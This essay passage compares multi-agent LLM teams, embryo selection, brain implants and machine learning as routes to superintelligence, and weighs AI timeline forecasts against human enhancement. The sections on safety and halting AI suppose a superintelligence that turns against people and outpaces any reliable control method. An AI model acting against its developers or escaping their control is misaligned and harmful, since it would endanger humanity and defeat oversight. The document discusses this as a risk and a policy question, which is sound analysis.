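Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory filings while others follow the news, and a coordinator combines their findings. Dividing the work this way raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. Planning in Minecraft, a building game, does not divide well. A single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used its budget on messages about these tasks.

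Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The office tasks were an exception, since single agents solved 63 per cent of them and one kind of team still did slightly better. The strongest models in the study were from 2025, including GPT-5. If the pattern holds, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used a stricter budget that counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model generates while reasoning. On questions that required combining several facts, single agents were the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

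They also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose one agent reads all the evidence, while a team's final member reads only messages that other agents wrote from it. The first agent could write the same messages and reason from them in the same way, so its lowest achievable error is never higher than the final member's. The proof assumes that the agent makes full use of what it reads. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the evidence first may do better.

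Comparing a team with one attempt by one model can be misleading even when the tasks suit teams. A fairer comparison lets the model answer several times and takes the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared against repeated attempts. In one study, single attempts averaged 67.0 per cent, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent. The vote also took less computation, because the debate began with the same five answers and then continued.

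Discussion can lower accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones. Suppose each round of debate corrects 30 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones. If 60 per cent of the agents start out right, one round raises that share by 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If 80 per cent start out right, the share falls by 2 points. Gains and losses balance when 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75 per cent, start out right. This simple model leaves out how many agents hold each view, but it shows why debate may help weak agents and harm strong ones.

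Debate also takes more computation as teams grow. If each of n agents reads every other agent's last message, they read n(n − 1) messages per round. With prompts and answers of equal length, two rounds among five agents take as much computation as 20 separate answers, and two rounds among ten agents take as much as 65.

Communication helps more when agents hold different information. If three agents each know one digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the total is odd, any two of them can only guess, but all three together can be certain. But agents do not always share what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-option question among several agents, their debate scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

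Correlated errors are an extreme problem for copies of one model, because their shared training is likely to make them repeat many of the same mistakes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats coordinated groups of AI agents as a plausible route to superintelligence, but attributes much of the strength of human organisations to members who specialise in different things. It calls whether copies of a single model can gain the same benefit from different instructions and information "an open research question".

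## Why did machine learning outpace the other routes?

By late 2026, AI had moved well ahead of genetic selection, brain implants and human networks. The table gives a measured trend for each route that has one, and two for AI.

| Route | Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Variance in test scores explained between siblings | about 4% (2019) | about 13% (2026) |
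| Brain implants | Fastest cursor control, in bits per second | 3.7 (2017) | just over 10 (2026) |
| Human-computer teams | Advantage over a computer alone at chess | enough to win tournaments (2005) | too small to win games (early 2020s) |
| Groups of people | Group test scores | no series over time | no series over time |
| AI | Length of task completed half the time | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
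| AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 162 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

The later figures for embryo selection and implants come from the companies themselves, and the 2019 figure is the accuracy implied by Ehud Karavani's estimate of the gain. Psychologists' tests of small groups only rank the groups against one another, so they can't show a trend over time. The task lengths come from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. The research institute Epoch AI compiles the index from many standard tests, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

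These scales cannot be converted into one another, and comparing growth rates across them is also misleading. The same progress, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, appears as a roughly ninety-fold increase in task length but a 19 per cent rise in Epoch's index, from 126 to 150. Variance explained cannot exceed 100 per cent, and tripling it raises the expected gain in IQ only about 1.8-fold.

Comparing what each route has delivered is safer. In 2026, the first child born after polygenic embryo selection was six years old, and the best implant users could control a cursor as well as people using a mouse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March.

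### How far can the AI figures be trusted?

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its testers give an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 16-hour task. METR calls h the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

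Time-horizon estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimated lengths for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in the task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Even a 60 per cent cut would leave Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 128 minutes, about 37 times GPT-4's.

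Part of the growth in AI time horizons was also easier than it looks. The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Results on software are also a poor guide to other work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that even AI research is much messier than METR's tests. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, based on the companies' own data. Forecasts based on METR's tests and Epoch's index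 gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long.

Naam's objection is a strong argument against using the METR curve to predict when AI will do a year's work. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that AI has outpaced the other routes, because OpenAI estimates that success on its own longer research tasks doubled in seven months. No measure of embryo selection, implants or group performance has changed that fast.

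### Training without understanding the brain

Vinge thought intelligence amplification would be easier than AI because building a mind would first require "figuring out what we really are". That premise was wrong, because researchers found a way to make programs improve by adjusting to examples without ever working out how the brain produces intelligence.

A one-number program shows how this works. The program multiplies its input by a weight w, and its task is to learn that an input of 2 should give 6. If w starts at 1, the program answers 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w will reduce the error. The training rule moves w against the slope by a small fraction, say 0.05:

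new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

The program now outputs 3.6, and its squared error falls to 5.76. One more step raises w to 2.28 and cuts the squared error to about 2.1. Further steps bring w close to 3, although nobody wrote "multiply by 3" into the program. A large language model works on the same principle, but it has billions of weights or more and is trained to predict the next word in passages of text.

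Researchers call this kind of step-by-step search hill climbing, or descent when the aim is to reduce an error. In his 1993 essay, Vinge described hill-climbing problems as a job for human-computer teams, with people's intuition guiding the search. In machine learning, computers came to do nearly all of the search on their own.

Vinge was roughly right about what AI research would be like. He expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and imagined researchers whose first success would surprise them because they had only been adjusting some parameters. He was wrong to assume that researchers would have to learn how the mind works from these experiments before they could produce one. The idea of a network of simple connected units came loosely from the brain, but engineers could build and train such networks without knowing what most of the brain's connections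 do.

### What the Internet contributed

Machine learning needs examples to train on, and networks of people supplied them. In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the Internet. They had paid tens of thousands of people through Amazon's online marketplace, Mechanical Turk, to check what the pictures showed. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network called AlexNet on 1.2 million of these labelled images. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at the contents of each picture. AlexNet failed on 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

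Language models drew on the network even more directly. To train GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI wanted web pages that people had found worth reading, so it collected about eight million pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three points from users' votes. Users who were sharing links with one another had thus unintentionally helped filter the model's training data.

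Vinge saw faster progress in the Internet than in any of his other projects, and he listed the growing size of its archives among the reasons. He expected the combination of people and machines to benefit. The archives turned out to be more useful to AI, because no person could read much of them. GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or very roughly 225 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,700 years to read that much.

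AI does not always depend on human records. The chess program Leela learned by playing against itself, because the rules of chess determine who won. No comparable rules determine whether a paragraph is sensible, so language models had to start from what people had written. In that respect, AI grew partly out of the network route it outpaced.

### Short cycles and immediate scores

A company can build and test a new machine learning model within months, while researchers using genetic selection have to wait for a child to grow up. If each attempt at improvement made a system 10 per cent better, one attempt every six months would give 50 attempts in 25 years and multiply the starting level by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. One attempt per human generation would bring a gain of only 10 per cent over the same period.

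Real AI development has moved faster than the example. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a new record on its index between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. Three companies built them, so each company could respond to the others' successes as well as its own.

Fast trials speed up the search for improvements, but they cannot produce improvements that the brain or the task does not allow. Researchers can give someone methylphenidate and test their memory the same afternoon, yet the drug's effects on healthy people are small. Implant decoders also improve quickly, because researchers can immediately measure how well the user controls the cursor, but the fastest users have only matched the speed of a healthy person using a mouse.

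The argument that immediate scores helped is stronger, because it can be tested within AI. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. This works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. According to Epoch AI, growth in its index rose around April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, roughly when companies began to rely more on this method and on models that reason at length before answering. Spending on computation was also rising, so the timing does not prove the cause.

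Progress has been weaker on tasks where nobody can check success quickly. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in one task, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

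OpenAI's figures fit this pattern less well. Its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models, even though a computer can test software. Ease of checking evidently explains part of the unevenness, and size, complexity and missing background knowledge probably explain much of the rest.

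Researchers can calculate an embryo's polygenic score immediately, but they can't check the prediction until the child is old enough to test. Faster cycles of selection in a laboratory would not shorten that wait.

### Copying a success

A company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it can afford to run, while a university that has trained one excellent physicist needs just as many years to train the next. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) lists easy copying among the advantages Bostrom saw in digital minds, along with the ease of editing them and adding memory or processing power.

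Because a trained model is cheap to copy, its development cost can also be spread across many users. If training costs $100 million and 10 million people use the model, each user's share is $10, plus the cost of running it. But every implant requires an operation, and every couple selecting embryos needs IVF. A well-run organisation is also hard to copy, because its success depends on habits and relationships that no document fully records.

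Pills are cheap to copy too, so cheap copying only matters when there is a large success to reproduce. Making a thousand copies of a model doesn't make the best one more intelligent. The copies help mainly by doing useful work, which brings in money and speeds up research on the next model.

In the other routes, the parts that are easy to copy are mostly software. A company can apply a polygenic score to any number of embryos, and Neuralink moved a decoder from one participant to another almost unchanged. These parts have also improved the fastest. Machine learning therefore sped up the rival routes somewhat while overtaking them.

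### Buying progress

AI developers can also improve a model by using more computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89).

Machine learning needs large increases in computation to improve, and its returns diminish as those of the other routes do. Choosing among 100 embryos instead of ten adds about 4 IQ points with a good polygenic score, and ten times as many electrodes did not make implant users ten times as fast. But engineers can keep multiplying the computation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing tenfold in just under two years. A woman having IVF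 cannot produce ten times as many eggs every two years, and a network of people cannot grow beyond the world's population.

The regularity of the power law also mattered because investors could estimate roughly how much a larger model would reduce the error before they paid for it, though they could not know which abilities would follow. Drug companies had no comparable rule for estimating how much another billion dollars would add to intelligence.

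Useful models then earned money that paid for more computers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. OpenAI's researchers also use the company's own AI, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices.

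Money did more to extend AI's lead than to create it. AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards, and the large investments came after its success. Brundage also cites Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology strongly affects how fast it progresses. Her finding is a reason to doubt that more funding would speed up the other routes, where nobody has shown that spending reliably produces results. It seems to apply less to AI since 2020, because much of the money has bought computation, which has a known effect on prediction error.

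### Consent, safety rules and law

Machine learning faced fewer ethical and legal limits than genetic enhancement or brain implants. An engineer can delete a failed model and start again, but nobody may treat a child that way, and an embryo cannot consent to an experiment that will affect its whole life. Scores of countries prohibit heritable genome editing. American regulators decide whether an implant trial may begin, but OpenAI did not need their approval to release ChatGPT in November 2022.

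These restrictions slow research on the human body, but they don't explain why all the other routes fell behind. Human networks and chess teams needed no permission, and they still fell behind. American clinics are already allowed to sell polygenic screening, and many healthy people take methylphenidate even though it isn't approved for enhancement, yet the gains from both are small.

Legal restrictions matter most for heritable editing, where the possible gains are large. Even without them, researchers would not know which variants to change or how to make hundreds of edits safely. A reckless programme might learn faster, but its mistakes would harm the children, which is the strongest objection to such experiments whether or not they are legal.

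### Recalcitrance by route

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power (design effort) divided by recalcitrance (resistance to improvement). Of these causes, money, computation and researchers add to optimization power, while biological limits and difficult problems add to recalcitrance. The equation has no term for waiting, so the twenty years a child takes to grow up must be counted separately, as a delay between the effort and its result.

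AI has improved quickly, but whether this means it has low recalcitrance depends on the scale used to measure progress. If computing capacity stands for all optimization power and doubles every seven months, optimization power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Since September 2024, the record on Epoch's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year. By this rough calculation, recalcitrance on that scale must have more than tripled each year, because optimization power more than tripled while the rate of improvement stayed the same.

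Measuring progress by task length gives the opposite result. By METR's estimate, task length has doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024. That is about a 17-fold increase each year, so the minutes gained each year grow by the same factor. If effort grew only 3.3-fold a year, recalcitrance must have fallen by about 80% each year. Neither result can be called the true one until somebody finds a scale that better measures intelligence itself.

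A comparison of what stands in the way of further effort is more informative:

- **Drugs and schooling.** Correcting a deficiency or adding a missing year of basic education is fairly easy. Resistance rises sharply for people who are already healthy and well taught.
- **Embryo selection.** Larger genetic studies brought quick gains, but one round may already be close to the limit set by common variants and the number of embryos.
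- **Implants.** Engineers have made steady progress in restoring lost abilities. Going beyond a healthy person's abilities may require a way around the brain's slow rate of deliberate choice, and nobody knows of one.
- **Groups.** Better tools and rules help, but communication costs, shared mistakes and conflicting interests grow with size.
- **AI.** More data, computation and training have kept producing gains, at a rapidly rising cost.

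In 2015 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day block further progress in AI, and that it might also limit human intelligence. Brundage quotes his remark that whales and elephants have larger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Epoch's index shows no such limit on AI up to mid-2026, though it is built from existing tests and could miss difficulties in kinds of work they leave out.

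AI has also begun to speed up its own development. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause.

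That conclusion is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of it came from progress becoming easier for a time, as reinforcement learning opened up new gains. In Bostrom's terms, Davidson describes a fall in recalcitrance, while METR's explanation is mainly a rise in optimization power. Either way, AI was far ahead of the other routes before this acceleration began.

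### Was biology slow or only neglected?

Advocates of human enhancement can argue instead that biology fell behind because few people have worked on making healthy people more intelligent, and because fear of eugenics has discouraged donors, scientists and governments. On this view, biology might have done much better with even a small share of the money that went into AI. One way to judge this claim is to ask which delays unlimited money would remove.

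| Delay | Would unlimited money remove it? |
|---|---|
| Collecting DNA and test scores from millions of people | Mostly |
| Learning to make healthy human eggs from stem cells | Partly, by an unknown amount |
| Testing implants in patients | Partly, since more people could take part at once but side effects may take years to appear |
| Learning how the brain represents ideas | Partly, by an unknown amount |
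| Waiting for a child to grow up | No |
| Learning whether very large genetic gains are safe over a lifetime | No |
| Building chips and data centres for AI | Mostly, subject to construction times |

Neglect is a convincing explanation for the slow progress in making eggs from stem cells, a step that would make iterated embryo selection possible. More teams could have tried more methods at once, but nobody can say how much sooner they would have succeeded, because a research programme can follow the wrong lead for years. Neglect is also a plausible explanation for slow progress on drugs. Regulators approve medicines to treat diseases, so companies have little reason to search for substances that raise the intelligence of healthy people.

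More money could not have shortened the longest delay, the 20 to 25 years Bostrom allowed for children born from selected embryos to grow up and start productive work. Even if unlimited funding had eliminated every other delay when his book appeared in 2014, those children would not start work until between 2034 and 2039.

Starting embryo selection earlier would have helped only a little. If a donor had somehow paid in 2008 for a genetic score that perfectly captured the effect of common variants on IQ, the first children selected with it would be about 17 in 2026. Choosing among ten embryos would have raised their IQ by about 9 points on average, too little to compete with machine learning, which became useful to millions of people while these children were at school.

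Slow returns also help to explain why genetic enhancement has been neglected. An investor who wants a 10 per cent annual return values $1 million due in one year at about $909,000 today, and $1 million due in 25 years at about $92,000. Even if nobody objected to genetic enhancement, a funder would need unusual patience to prefer it. Governments can be that patient, as their heavy spending on schools shows.

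Neural networks also went through periods of neglect, around 1970 and again in the 1990s, when most AI researchers lost interest in them. A few kept working on them with little money, and AlexNet's result in 2012 changed their colleagues' minds within a few years because anyone could run the program and check its answers. A genetics laboratory that made an equally important advance that year would still be waiting for the children to grow old enough for their abilities to be assessed.

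## Could the slower routes still affect an AI takeoff?

A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 around 2052, so a couple using the best embryo selection on sale today cannot expect their child to work in research much before 2050. Genetic enhancement could therefore affect an AI takeoff only if the takeoff starts late or lasts for decades, or if governments hold it back. Enhancements for adults could arrive sooner, but none has yet made healthy people much more intelligent.

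### When forecasters expect AI to catch up

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, publishes some of the best-known forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A child conceived in 2027 would be a baby in mid-2028 and a toddler in mid-2030.

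In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter. It also introduced a simple way of checking them, based on how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that they now work 2 times as fast as they would without AI, that the part of this number above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. This gives

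time remaining = log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028.

The present speed-up is uncertain. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 times in an internal survey in April. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 delays the automated coder only to the spring of 2030. The doubling time matters more, but it would have to be about six years instead of five months to delay the automated coder to 2052.

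An automated coder falls short of superintelligence. The group's next milestone is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for this was less than two and a half years away. All the August dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group's model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

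A larger panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, held in April and May, of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

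The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. If we include that chance, the probability of AGI is roughly 0.8 × 25 = 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions. On these numbers, the child conceived in 2027 would have slightly better than even odds of reaching 25 before AGI.

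The panel may be underestimating AI, though. It expected the best system to complete 3- to 4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's near-term software forecasts, but a weaker reason to distrust its 2050 date for AGI. The survey's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every desk job at an affordable price, and an AI company could have an automated coder many years before that.

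### Which routes would be ready?

The table shows how old the child would be if AI matched the top human experts in various years, and which enhancements might be ready by then. The year 2029 is close to Kokotajlo's median, 2050 and 2065 come from the panel, and 2040 lies in between.

| AI matches top experts in | Age of a child conceived in 2027 | Enhancements that might be ready |
|---|---|---|
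| 2029 | 1 | Better software, teamwork and institutions for today's adults |
| 2040 | 12 | Also implants, if anyone finds a way to make them help healthy people think |
| 2050 | 22 | Also a few young researchers from embryos selected once |
| 2065 | 37 | Also the first adults from repeated selection, if it works in humans by about 2034 |

The last row assumes five years for ten laboratory generations, a birth around 2040 and 25 years to grow up. The first adults who had many edits as embryos would probably not start work before 2075, which is too late for any of these dates.

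The children in the third row would also be few and have only a small advantage. One round of embryo selection adds about 7 IQ points at best, and most parents will not use it. A large effect on research by 2050 would need a method that adds much more, and no such method exists for human embryos today.

The years in the table mark the start of a takeoff. If the takeoff then lasted for decades, people who grew up during it could still influence how it ended, but Bostrom considered such a slow takeoff improbable.

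A commenter raised the same difficulty with *New cause area*, an online post that recommends human intelligence amplification to donors. The commenter objected that an enhanced child would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, so if AGI arrived within 15 years, enhanced people would miss the most important period. *New cause area* argued that over a horizon of 40 to 50 years, bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still meaningfully reduce the risk to humanity. The commenter found this only partly convincing because it assumes AI progress will be slow.

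To justify funding the slower routes, a donor only has to believe that AI might develop slowly. Halstead's figures give a 20 per cent chance that even the automated coder will still not exist in January 2035, and the panel's figures make AGI more likely than not to come after 2050. Work on human eggs grown from stem cells would be valuable in those futures and nearly worthless in the others, so its expected value is much lower than its value if AI stalls. At least one funder is willing to take that risk. *SFF's HSEE grant round* invites applications for projects that would speed up human intelligence amplification.

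### Would smarter people make AI safer or only faster?

In a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that enhancing people first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, was perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He expected machines to overtake enhanced people anyway, because the ultimate limits of information processing are far higher in a machine than in any biological brain. Enhancement would make this happen sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it worthwhile on balance, because more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

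The argument holds only if enhancement speeds up safety research more than AI development. Suppose that without enhancement, superintelligence would arrive in 20 years and a reliable way to control it would take 30. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both kinds of work, superintelligence would arrive in 10 years and the control method in 15. The gap would shrink from 10 years to 5, but superintelligence would still arrive before anyone could reliably control it.

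The result changes if part of the work on AI does not depend on clever researchers. Suppose that ten of the 20 years go into building chips and data centres, which enhanced people cannot speed up. If they do the rest of the work twice as fast, superintelligence arrives in 10 + 5 = 15 years, the same year as the safety method. If they work three times as fast, superintelligence takes a little over 13 years and the safety method takes 10. Enhancement therefore favours safety more when more of AI's progress comes from buying computation, which has been a major source of that progress.

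Safety work may also have fixed delays, because some experiments cannot be done until the most advanced models exist. Enhanced people would choose their own jobs, and AI companies can offer very high salaries for work on capabilities. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on which work they choose, which a government or donor could influence by paying for safety research.

By the time selected children grow up, AI systems may also be doing most of the research on AI, and then a few thousand brilliant people would add little to its speed. They could still be useful for judging the AI systems' work. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that researchers have no way to check whether a safety plan written by an AI is sound. If that is still true when AI systems supply plenty of research effort, better human judgment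 would remain scarce.

Higher intelligence could raise other dangers. Pearce, a philosopher whose theory of a biological explosion comes later in this section, repeats a quip by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Nobody has measured such a rate, but the worry is reasonable. As technology makes mass destruction easier, having more very able people means having more who could cause it, and most forms of enhancement would not improve their motives.

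### Halting AI until people are smarter

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. They want governments to halt its development, and they think smarter humans could make it possible to end the halt.

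*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's website, argues that alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is probably solvable in principle but looks far beyond present researchers if they must succeed on the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a superintelligence that turned against people might leave nobody to try again. Smarter people might solve alignment on the first try, and they would come "pre-aligned", since they share basic motives and values with everyone else and other people can usually follow their reasoning.

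Shared values may not survive a very large increase in ability. Someone who fears machines far smarter than people should also be uneasy about people far smarter than anyone alive who still have the usual appetite for status and power. This concern is strong for a hypothetical person with an IQ of 300 but weaker for the gains these advocates usually discuss. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes strong amplification as 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take a person from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. People of that kind already exist, and others have long experience of living and working with them. Unlike AIs, they also develop slowly, in view of parents, teachers and colleagues.

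The greater problem is the length of the halt. A single round of selection cannot produce a gain of 30 points, so the halt would have to last until a stronger method existed and the children had grown up. That would be about 2065 if repeated selection worked by 2034, or at least 2075 if the world waited for embryos with many edits.

Other proposals would delay AI for much less time. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. The child conceived in 2027 would be four at the end of a two-year delay that began in 2030, and 12 at the end of a delay to 2040.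 Safety researchers and governments could use the extra time at once, but enhanced children would still be too young to help.

A long halt is also harder to enforce than a short one, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Suppose such a system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. It would need 25,000 after two years, about 100 after ten, and less than one after 17. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but they couldn't find every group with 100. If restrictions on research slowed the halving to once every five years, a project would still need about 3,000 chips after 25 years. A halt lasting decades would therefore require either controlling research as well as hardware, or dismantling the factories that make advanced chips.

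Researchers at MIRI have drafted an international agreement for this purpose. They believe it could work technically if governments adopted it now, but accept that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. If a long halt broke down after 15 years, the race might resume with better algorithms before the first strongly enhanced children had even been born. This is a serious risk of depending on enhancement. Supporters can answer that if alignment is beyond today's researchers, a shorter delay only postpones the disaster. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is, and the record of embryo selection and implants does not help to settle that.

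### Could AI speed up the biology?

Enhancement might arrive sooner if AI helped to develop it. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that systems more capable than GPT-4 and AlphaFold 2 (which predicts protein shapes), but still short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), could speed up the science needed to engineer better brains. The post imagines larger brains and skulls, and digital additions. In that scenario, biological superintelligence would avoid the alignment problem altogether if it arrived before AGI.

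AI can plausibly shorten the parts of the work that consist of searching and calculating. It could search existing genetic data for variants that affect the brain, propose more precise editing enzymes, predict where an enzyme might cut by mistake, and improve decoders that interpret implant signals. It could also plan experiments and use laboratory robots to run many at once.

However, living cells and people limit how fast the research can go. Running a thousand batches of stem cells side by side would not make any of them mature into eggs or sperm sooner. Larger genetic studies need volunteers to give DNA and take tests. A pregnancy takes nine months, and a harm that appears at the age of 40 takes 40 years to observe directly.

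The fixed steps limit how much AI could shorten the wait. Visscher and colleagues' 30 years for editing to become possible, plus 25 years for the children to grow up, makes 55. If AI made the laboratory research ten times as fast, the 30 years would shrink to three and the total to 28, slightly more than half. Excellent AI tutors might prepare some of the children to start research at 18 instead of 25, which would bring the total down to 21 years. Further improvements in AI would remove little of that, because 18 of those years would be the children growing up.

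AI might shorten the safety trials by predicting the effects of a genetic change so well that nobody felt a need to wait to observe them. Parents and regulators would then have to trust predictions about genomes that no living person has. Those predictions would be least reliable for the largest changes, where the trials matter most.

Treatments for adults would gain more from AI because researchers would not have to wait for children to grow up. If an AI system found a drug or a pattern of brain stimulation that greatly improved reasoning, researchers could test it on adults within months and look for common side effects within a few years. But present drugs have small effects, and nobody knows what an implant should change to make a healthy person reason better. AI could help answer that question, but it is unclear how soon.

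Timing is also a problem for the whole plan. An AI that could do 30 years of biology in three would probably also speed up AI research, where computer experiments don't have to wait for cells to grow. If the useful period began with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ends when AI matches the top experts, it would last about six years by Kokotajlo's median forecast.

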